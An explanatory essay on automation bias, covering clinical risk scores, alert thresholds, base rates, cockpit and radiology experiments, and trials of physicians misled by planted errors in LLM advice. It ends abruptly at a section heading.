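# Automation bias in decisions based on alerts, risk scores and thresholds, and how biased inputs lead to unfair outcomes

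## How alerts, risk scores and thresholds shape a decision

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s by studying pilots in highly automated cockpits. Researchers now look for the same tendency in doctors, judges, caseworkers and police officers, who often make decisions with a computer's estimate in front of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that evidence of automation bias has accumulated in tasks that people do with generative AI.

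A separate problem is that the estimate itself may be wrong more often for some groups than for others because the data behind it are skewed. Anyone who follows the estimate without checking it passes on these errors, some of which they could have caught. Institutions usually respond to both problems with human oversight, in which a person can check, change or stop what an automated system advises or does. How well this works depends on what information the person receives and how they use it.

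### From a patient's record to a decision at the bedside

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied a warning system on four general wards at Stanford Hospital in California. Software from Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 31 clinical measures from the patient's record. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is for a person or case.

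A model's target is the outcome it learns to predict, which must be something in the records. Here the target is any of four events: a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest, or death in hospital. Staff decide on the calls and transfers, so the model partly predicts how colleagues will react to a sick patient. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as a transfer stands in for worsening illness.

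Stanford set its threshold, the value at which a score triggers or advises an action, at 65. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and the doctor received an alert, a signal issued when a measurement or score crosses a set value. The alert prompted them to meet briefly and go through a checklist of possible causes. It required no particular treatment, and they could override it, meaning decide against its advice. The hospital chose 65 because an earlier validation study found that this cutoff maximised precision and recall, at 20% each. One alert in five was right, and the alerts caught one in five of the patients who went on to deteriorate.

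A patient who scores 64.9 and one who scores 65.1 are medically almost the same, but only the second triggers an alert. Gallo and colleagues estimated the effect of crossing this threshold by comparing about 950 patients whose highest score fell within seven points of it. The risk of a rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points), it was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included patients more than nine points from the threshold, and deaths did not clearly fall. The study also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the alert or the conversation that followed. Still, it is decent evidence that setting a threshold on a continuous score can change what happens to patients near it.

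Decisions based on a score can create a feedback loop by producing the data used to make later scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, faced this problem when they tested an Epic score that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their definition of a sepsis case relied partly on whether clinicians had ordered antibiotics and cultures. An alert may prompt those orders and so help make its own prediction appear correct. Sepsis rates at their hospitals did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect there was small.

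### What a coloured band adds and hides

Software often shows staff a colour or a word instead of the underlying number. *Clinical and economic impact of digital dashboards on hospital inpatient care* describes dashboards as digital summaries that can combine data from several sources, calculate risk scores and display selected information, for example in traffic-light colours. A score's own rules may also set the risk bands. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* describes the National Early Warning Score, in which a patient gets points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. A total of up to 4 points is low risk, 5 or 6 is medium, and 7 or more is high. The hospital calls its response team when a patient reaches the high band.

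Colour bands make a busy screen quick to scan and lead colleagues to act more alike. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* gives this consistency as their main benefit, because fixed red, amber and green limits reduce the differences that appear when clinicians each judge alone, especially when they are tired or overloaded. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) reports that, in a survey about a proposed wildfire-risk app in Los Angeles County, 53% of participants preferred a colour band and 27% preferred a number. Participants who saw the draft screens still asked what "72/100 High Risk" really meant.

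Grouping risk scores into bands discards information. For example, a patient may change category when their score rises from 6 points to 7, but not when it rises from 7 to 12. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) reports that risk tools in US criminal justice convert probabilities into levels such as "medium", generally without indicating how uncertain the level is. It also found little evidence that such categories lead to better-informed decisions. The rules behind colour coding can be hard to find too. Nine of the ten patient-safety dashboards in *An analysis of the structure and content of dashboards* used colour coding, but only two came with a full set of definitions for their measures.

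Colour ratings also show little about change over time. Managers interviewed for *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of Australian public hospitals, complained of red flags that alarmed the board over mere random variation. In *Leveraging Qualitative Insights for Dashboard Development to Address Perinatal Health Inequalities*, users of a planned dashboard on health inequalities around birth wanted traffic lights to mark gaps between ethnic groups, but found red-amber-green ratings shallow compared with charts that track a measure over months. NHS England (2019) has been urging English hospitals to use such charts for the same reason. An unwarranted red at least prompts someone to check, whereas a patient just under the threshold shows the same green as one far below it, and nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look again at either patient.

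### How often a flag is right

Suppose 200 people in a group of 10,000 (2%) have a condition. A system correctly flags 80% of them, but also flags 10% of the 9,800 people who don't have it. This produces 160 true flags and 980 false ones, so only 14% of the 1,140 flags are correct.

Each of these percentages has a name:

- The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group, here 2%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, here 10%.
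- The false-negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it does not flag, here 20%, or 40 people.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 14%.

When only 2% of people are ill, a system that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people will be wrong about most of the people it flags. Someone who hears only those two rates may well expect most flags to be right. But the healthy outnumber the ill by 49 to 1, so 10% of the healthy is many more people than 80% of the ill. If 20% of people were ill, the same system would produce 1,600 true flags and 800 false ones for every 10,000 people, and two flags in three would be right.

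Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Ill people flagged | Well people flagged | Ill people missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 180 (90%) | 2,450 (25%) | 20 | 7% |
| As above | 160 (80%) | 980 (10%) | 40 | 14% |
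| Higher | 120 (60%) | 392 (4%) | 80 | 23% |

Raising the threshold from the middle row spares 588 healthy people a false alarm but misses 40 more ill ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and on how many flags the staff can work through. No statistic of the model settles this. The usual summary of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. Because the AUC covers all thresholds at once, *Transforming sepsis management* recommends also judging a model by its error rates at the threshold clinicians will use.

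Real figures can look much like the invented ones. For the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the Epic sepsis score silently through nearly 32,000 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The AUC was a respectable 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 the score caught 62% of cases, but only 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one. That calculation counts each stay once. When the researchers judged the score hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of alerts were true, or 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would see. Local tuning, which this version of the model lacked, would probably help.

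Tuning a model to local patients does not remove the need to choose a threshold. All four US health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the same model to their own patients, yet the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, a patient scoring 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

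A second group of 10,000 people might have the same base rate but scores that are too low, perhaps because they see doctors less often and have fewer signs of illness in their records. At the same threshold, the system flags only 50% of the 200 who are ill, so it misses 100 people instead of the 40 it misses in the first group. If the low scores also cut the false-positive rate in the second group, say to 4%, then 100 of its 492 flags are correct. This is a positive predictive value of 20%, compared with 14% in the first group. An auditor who compared only these values would conclude that the system works better for the second group, even though it misses half of the ill people in that group.

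The Boston data show a similar gap by age. The sepsis score caught 35% of cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69, though its flags were right more often for the young (23% against 14%). The young group had only 54 cases, so its figures are rough. The gap in cases caught could arise without skewed data, because a single threshold applied to groups with different base rates can produce unequal miss rates. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so the low scores of young patients may be correct on average, and the model was better at ranking young patients than old ones. In the invented example, by contrast, need was equal and the whole gap came from the scores. Someone who sees only unequal miss rates cannot tell which situation they are in.

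Published tests often omit even the miss rates. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the base rate, but they compared groups by AUC, which does not measure how many people a given threshold misses. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* noted that the vendor of Epic's deterioration score did not report performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex, and that it remained unclear which score was best to act on.

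### When a mistake counts as automation bias

In the first group of 10,000, the system flags 1,140 people and leaves 8,860 unflagged, and staff can make errors with either group. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as when a doctor treats one of the 980 flagged but healthy people for the condition despite normal test results in the chart. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when a doctor sends home one of the 40 unflagged ill patients even though the patient is plainly unwell. Scores that are too low cause harm mostly through omissions. Even if a hospital carefully reviews every flag, that review will not find the 100 ill people in the second group who were never flagged.

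Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject an algorithm's advice even where it is better than their own judgement. Researchers have observed this in people who had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts after receiving many false or unimportant ones. It could plausibly develop when there are 24 false alerts for every true one. Selective adherence means following a score when it fits one's existing beliefs, for example about a group, and disregarding it when it does not.

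In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count following a wrong score as automation bias only if evidence against it was within reach, a condition they keep from older psychological work. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows the bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. Evidence is within reach if a person with the expertise of the role, making a full effort, could have recognised the conflict. Evidence in the files does not qualify if finding it would take more time than the job allows. The same missed illness may therefore be due to a doctor's bias on a quiet ward and to management's failure on an overloaded one. This condition also makes the bias hard to count outside the laboratory, since hospital and court records rarely show what a person had time to look at.

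The three philosophers then divide the bias by what the person did with the evidence. In weak automation bias, which they regard as a form of negligence, the person never looked at it. In strong automation bias, the person saw that the evidence contradicted the system but followed the system anyway, as some pathologists did in an experiment when they gave up correct estimates for wrong ones from an AI. The philosophers call this epistemic deference, which means treating a judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from. A rule that makes people open the file before they decide could therefore reduce weak bias without affecting strong bias.

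The category of strong bias is easier to dispute. An unsure person who knows that the system has a good record may be reasonable to defer to it, and "bias" then seems the wrong word. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can do, however confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who rates an applicant with irregular income as probably creditworthy, knows that the scoring system has seen few such applicants, and still accepts its "high risk" label because it has usually been right. The example is convincing mainly because the officer knows about this specific weakness. Without such knowledge, we cannot tell from one bad result whether the person was biased or followed a sensible policy that failed once. In the pathology experiment, 29 of the 67 changes of mind were improvements.

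A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues offers better evidence that people sometimes set aside a firm judgement of their own because advice is labelled as coming from an AI. Players first judged for themselves whether a stranger would cooperate and then received advice. Among those who thought the stranger very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. A game among strangers cannot show how often professionals do this in their own field.

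People may also follow a score that they do not trust. In a survey cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because a decision backed by a tool carried less personal and professional risk. The outcome for the defendant may be the same as if they had trusted the score, but the cause is an incentive, which training people to be more sceptical would not change.

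### Four views of where the fault lies

Researchers place the main fault at different points in this chain, and the worked example can hold all four positions.

- On one view people stop checking what the machine tells them, so they treat the 980 healthy people as ill and overlook the 40 ill people who set off no alert.
- Others think that people too often ignore good scores and alerts, and worry most about the 160 true flags that staff may dismiss.
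- A third camp holds that the data are skewed before anyone sees the score, so that the 60 additional missed people in the second group were lost before any doctor or nurse was involved.
- The remaining view puts the fault in how institutions use thresholds: somebody chose the line, the number of staff behind it and the price of an override.

The first two views lead to opposite predictions about how often working professionals follow a wrong score. All four are relevant to whether human review reduces or increases unequal treatment, since a reviewer may correct a skewed score or add a prejudice to it. Those who blame the data have to show that skewed inputs can be corrected without moving the unfairness elsewhere. If the problem is inattention, better designs and working practices should reduce over-reliance, and a legal duty of human oversight might protect people. A human reviewer can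 do much less if the problem lies in the data or the institution.

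## The view that people stop checking what the machine tells them

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper about the people who supervise automated plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches a system that nearly always works and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed to experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators who rarely do the job by hand also lose the skill, and then need it when something unusual has gone wrong. She concluded that automation therefore calls for more training, though those who buy it often expect to need less.

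In this argument, the problem comes from the job that automation leaves people, whether or not they are lazy or gullible. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 8,860 had no flag, and 40 of those, about one in 220, were ill. A doctor who wanted to find the 40 would have to look through all 8,860 on top of the day's other work. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, would expect most doctors to stop looking before long.

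In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined terms that the field adopted. Misuse is relying on automation more than one should, for instance by failing to monitor it. Disuse is leaving automation unused because one trusts it too little, even though it does the job better. Both happen, but those who regard misuse as the greater danger argue that it is harder to notice, since people have few occasions to discover that they have stopped checking a system that is usually right.

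### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Mosier and colleagues (1992) in which pilots faced an engine fire in a simulator. Some of the pilots had an automated checklist, which wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional paper checklist made the same mistake, so the automated checklist accounts for about 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate.

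Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) then tested whether an aid could make people worse at a task they could do alone. Students flew a simple simulated flight and had to react to events shown on their gauges. Some had a computer that also monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right, so students could catch its mistakes by checking them. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and they did worse at monitoring than students without it. They also followed wrong prompts that contradicted both their training and the gauges. The missed events are stronger evidence that the aid made people worse, because the unaided students had the same gauges.

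In 1998, Mosier and colleagues found that airline pilots made the same kinds of error as students in a laboratory, even though the students had little at stake. Experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

Accidents are weaker evidence, though people in the field often cite them. During the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as threats. Its crews fired, and three airmen died. Investigators found that the operators had followed the classification despite noticing that some of the system's displays were wrong. This looks like strong automation bias, but missile crews have very little time to decide, and there was no comparison group of crews who saw the same radar picture without the classification.

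### Effort, trust and attention

Mosier and Skitka attributed these errors to the wish to save effort. People take mental shortcuts where they can, and a prompt on a screen is a convenient one. The two researchers defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, draws on this account to explain that doctors overlook invented statements in a chatbot's answer because the easiest thing to do with a fluent answer is to accept it.

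Other researchers blame misplaced trust. They think people follow a wrong prompt because they believe the machine knows better, either from its reputation or from their own good experience with it. If so, those who think most highly of computers should follow wrong prompts most often. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link, though their own earlier work had found a strong one. They suggested that the results differed because checking was easier in the earlier work. All the relevant information was in plain view, so checking took almost no effort, and those who still followed the computer did so because they believed it. When information is harder to get, they suggested, effort and attention matter more than belief.

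This is a sensible way to reconcile the results, and it suggests that the remedy depends on how hard the system's advice is to check. A doctor who overlooks a contradicting test result on the same screen needs a more accurate idea of how often the system fails, but if finding that result means opening four other windows, the screen should be redesigned to make it easier to find.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation based on attention. People have a limited amount of it and direct it where it seems most needed. When a system works correctly time after time, they come to trust it and turn to other tasks. Usually nothing bad follows, so they check even less, until the system fails while nobody is watching. On this view, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process.

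The attention account also covers people who look at the contradicting instrument without taking in what it shows. They do not fit neatly into either weak bias (never looking) or strong bias (seeing the conflict and deferring), because they looked but did not notice the conflict. Eye-tracking or a log of opened files would wrongly record them as having checked.

A critic can reply that watching a reliable system less is rational. Checking takes time away from other patients, and few would want a doctor to recalculate every laboratory result by hand. To call reduced checking complacent, experimenters need some idea of how much checking would be right, and they rarely calculate it. The objection is weaker for the cockpit experiments, where checking took only a glance, than for hospitals, where it may take ten minutes per patient.

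### Conditions that make people check less

The effect of workload is clearest in experiments where people have several tasks. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who also had manual tasks missed more failures of an automated monitor when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People who only had to watch the monitor showed no difference. But Lyell and Coiera concluded in 2017, from studies of cancer detection and the computerised reading of heart traces, that doctors can show automation bias even with a single task.

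The result on constant reliability poses a problem for designers, because a more dependable system makes fewer errors but people are less likely to catch those that remain. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine's output when it is harder to check independently, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that difficulty of checking may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this hypothesis. A doctor can look directly at a spot that a system marks on a mammogram, whereas checking a diagnosis that a chatbot proposes in confident prose takes about as much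 reasoning as working one out from scratch.

Parasuraman and Manzey added that the bias grows when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's own analysis, and when it doesn't show its confidence level for the particular case. A pilot has less to work out from the instruction "Shut down engine 2" than from a display of both engines' temperatures. By that reasoning, the Stanford alert described earlier, which prompted a nurse and a doctor to confer but didn't recommend a treatment, should cause fewer commission errors than a message to start antibiotics.

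The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In some experiments, people relied on automation more when hurried, and in others they relied on it less.

### Wrong advice in medicine

In a 2012 systematic review of the medical evidence, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed measuring automation bias by negative consultations, in which a clinician first reaches the right answer and then switches to a wrong one after consulting the system. This leaves out cases that the clinician would have got wrong anyway. The rate of such switches ranged from 6% to 11% across medical fields, according to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They also cite a pooled estimate that faulty decision support raises the chance of a wrong judgement by 26% in relative terms, so doctors who misjudge 20 patients in 100 on their own would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice.

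Dratsch and colleagues (2023) reported far larger effects. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. With each image they saw a category that supposedly came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

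| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced readers graded more than half of the images incorrectly. An administrator who compared the groups in routine use, when the system is usually right, might conclude that experience no longer mattered.

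The size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen in routine screening, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The table also compares results after wrong suggestions with results after correct ones, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have graded the images alone. Part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped them.

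In an eye-tracking study from 2026, which Sánchez also reviews, ten readers from England's breast-screening service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. These are omission errors much like those of Skitka's students. The absence of a mark on the image apparently reassured readers who would otherwise have found the cancer. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes in the test.

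Evidence from real screening is more reassuring. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists. If the AI had made readers much less watchful overall, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, though the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not mark them, but the ones it helped them find seem to have made up for that.

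In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues described earlier, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone was wrong with the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since experts do not always judge the same image the same way twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

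The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to shift one's judgement towards a number one has been given. This seems less of a fault if the AI is about as good as the expert, because the average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually more accurate than either one. But the pathologists could not tell in which cases to give the AI less weight.

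Agreement with a wrong suggestion may also be coincidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, and an AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Difficult cases evidently mislead doctors and software in the same direction, so most of what looks like blind agreement would have happened even if the doctors had not seen the suggestion.

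The remaining 17 points may be automation bias, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Doctors with the assistant were also more likely to have the right diagnosis among their top three (74.6% against 62.3%). This benefit needs independent confirmation because the cases were unusually hard, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Still, studies that report how often professionals agree with wrong advice should also report the equivalent of the 38.8%.

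Doctors now also check text drafted by software. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot with 100 hospital admissions in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts. Polished text may have discouraged checking, or the juniors may have found less to fix in the style. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that putting a person in the loop relies on that person reviewing effectively and consistently, which does not always happen.

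### Doctors who rejected unsafe advice

Intensive-care doctors resisted bad advice well in a simulation by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The simulated ward had a monitor, a paper chart, a mannequin as the patient and a colleague playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their choice. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous because the doses were extremely high or low. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

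The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Some asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to a rejection, and including them raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. Junior doctors did about as well as senior ones, largely because they asked for help far more often.

Several features of the design made the advice easier to resist. The doctors had examined the patient and committed to a dose before they saw any advice. They were under no time pressure, knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients, and had to answer a direct question about whether to stop it. The dangerous doses were also extreme, whereas Dratsch's radiologists faced plausible errors on a scale where experts often disagree. The results show that doctors' deference depends on the circumstances, and they agree with the human-factors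 account, which predicts less automation bias when people have time, have formed their own view and can easily recognise the error.

The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data glanced at the recommendation 37% more often when it was unsafe than when it was safe, but they looked no more often at the patient's monitor or chart. They recognised that something was off but didn't go back to the evidence to find out why. The researchers also found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in how far doctors shifted their own doses towards the AI's, so a doctor may refuse to let the AI give a dangerous dose and still move their own dose some way towards it.

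### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's other prediction, that people lose abilities they no longer practise, has been tested much less in medicine. Sánchez's search found direct evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. These doctors use a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious spots on the video, but doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

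The drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) comes from 1,443 examinations, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. The patients examined without AI after it was introduced may have differed from those examined before, and the season or workload may have changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to waiting for a highlighted box and looked less actively when none could appear. That habit could fade within weeks if they worked without the AI again.

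The loss, if real, has to be weighed against the system's benefits. In two randomised trials, similar systems raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A clinic that always has the AI running might still find more adenomas than it would without the system, even if its doctors got somewhat worse at finding them unaided. The harm would fall on patients who are examined when the system is down or who have a kind of growth it does not recognise. Bainbridge thought the human operator was there to handle such cases.

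### Whether a colleague's mistake would mislead as much

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would still follow its wrong advice. Their trial was first released as the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and published in NEJM AI in 2026. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical references. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

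Blinded graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. Physicians who were given the planted errors averaged 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These figures include the unaltered cases, so the gap on the three altered ones was presumably larger. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the figures also include physicians who never saw the errors.

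The physicians in the trial were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. All of them had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. A follow-up with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports higher scores when the model's recommendations came with cues about its accuracy.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the result automation bias. They point out that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors, and that doctors' scores should be expected to drop when someone plants errors in advice from any source they trust. They interpret the trial as measuring the effect of misinformation that happened to come from a machine.

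The design cannot rule this out. In the trial that Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered as *Trust or Verify?*, both groups receive ChatGPT's advice. Neither group works without advice or gets the same errors from a person. The comparison shows that ChatGPT's bad advice is worse than its good advice. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but the size of the gap among trained physicians is still worth knowing.

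In an older experiment, reported in *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) sent eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received two pieces of wrong advice. The wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy in both groups of physicians, and the label made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI advice, but they followed it just as much.

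This is good support for Zwaan and her colleagues, but not conclusive. The experiment gave each participant only two wrong pieces of advice, so it could have missed a modest difference between the labels. In the trust game described earlier, by contrast, advice changed players' minds significantly only when it carried an AI label, and Festor and colleagues cite studies in which AI advice influenced people's final decisions more than human advice did. The colleague's standing probably matters too. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, a nurse who argued for the unsafe dose from a script changed the doctor's mind only 5% of the time.

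The studies differ in what they set beside the wrong advice, and that limits what each can establish:

| Study | Wrong AI advice compared with | Measures harm against working alone? | Separates AI from a human adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right AI advice | No | No |
| Eye-tracking study of ten readers | The same readers without AI | Yes | No |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | The same suggestions, hidden | Yes, imprecisely | No |
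| Qazi and colleagues | Unaltered AI advice | No | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | The same advice under a radiologist's name | No | Yes |

A trial could separate the two readings by combining these comparisons. It would give physicians the same cases and advice, with the same planted errors, but tell some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a respected colleague. A further group would work without advice, as a baseline for measuring the harm from each source. Some of the advice under each label would need to be correct, because people who follow an AI more when it is wrong may also follow it more when it is right. The researchers would record which test results each physician opened. If wrong advice did the same damage under both labels and physicians checked equally little, a general readiness to accept advice would explain the result. If it did more damage under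 the AI's name and physicians also checked less, that would be automation bias as Mosier and Skitka meant it.

Even if bad advice from software and from colleagues did equal damage, part of the human-factors researchers' argument would still hold. Doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the patient themselves, as Gaube and colleagues point out, whereas software can show its answer before they begin. A program can also repeat one error for every similar patient in a hospital, while a colleague advises on only a few cases. Gaube and colleagues suggest that showing AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. But the physicians in Qazi's trial could already choose whether to see the advice, and as a group they still did markedly worse when it contained errors.

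## The view that people too often ignore good scores and alerts

In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, doctors who distrusted the software and dismissed every flag would discard 160 correct warnings. Researchers who worry most about such losses usually start by asking how well experts predict without a score, a question that predates the cockpit experiments.

### Formulas and expert judgement

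In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing two ways of making a forecast from the facts of a case. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as informal thought, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. Both can use the same facts, including an interviewer's ratings, so the dispute is only about who or what should combine them. Meehl found about 20 studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime after prison. In almost all of them, the mechanical method did at least as well as the clinical one.

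*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement in predicting health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the experts were. The average gain is modest, but a formula that only matches an expert is usually cheaper.

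Formulas do well partly because they return the same answer for the same facts. The economist Mullainathan notes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's decisions vary from day to day. Such variation can make experts less accurate even if they give each fact the right weight on average.

Meehl accepted that people sometimes know something the formula doesn't. In his best-known example, an equation predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the man has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should override the equation. Meehl worried that experts override too often, because of details that turn out not to matter. Testing this requires data on experts overriding a formula, not just on experts working without one.

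### Losing faith after a mistake

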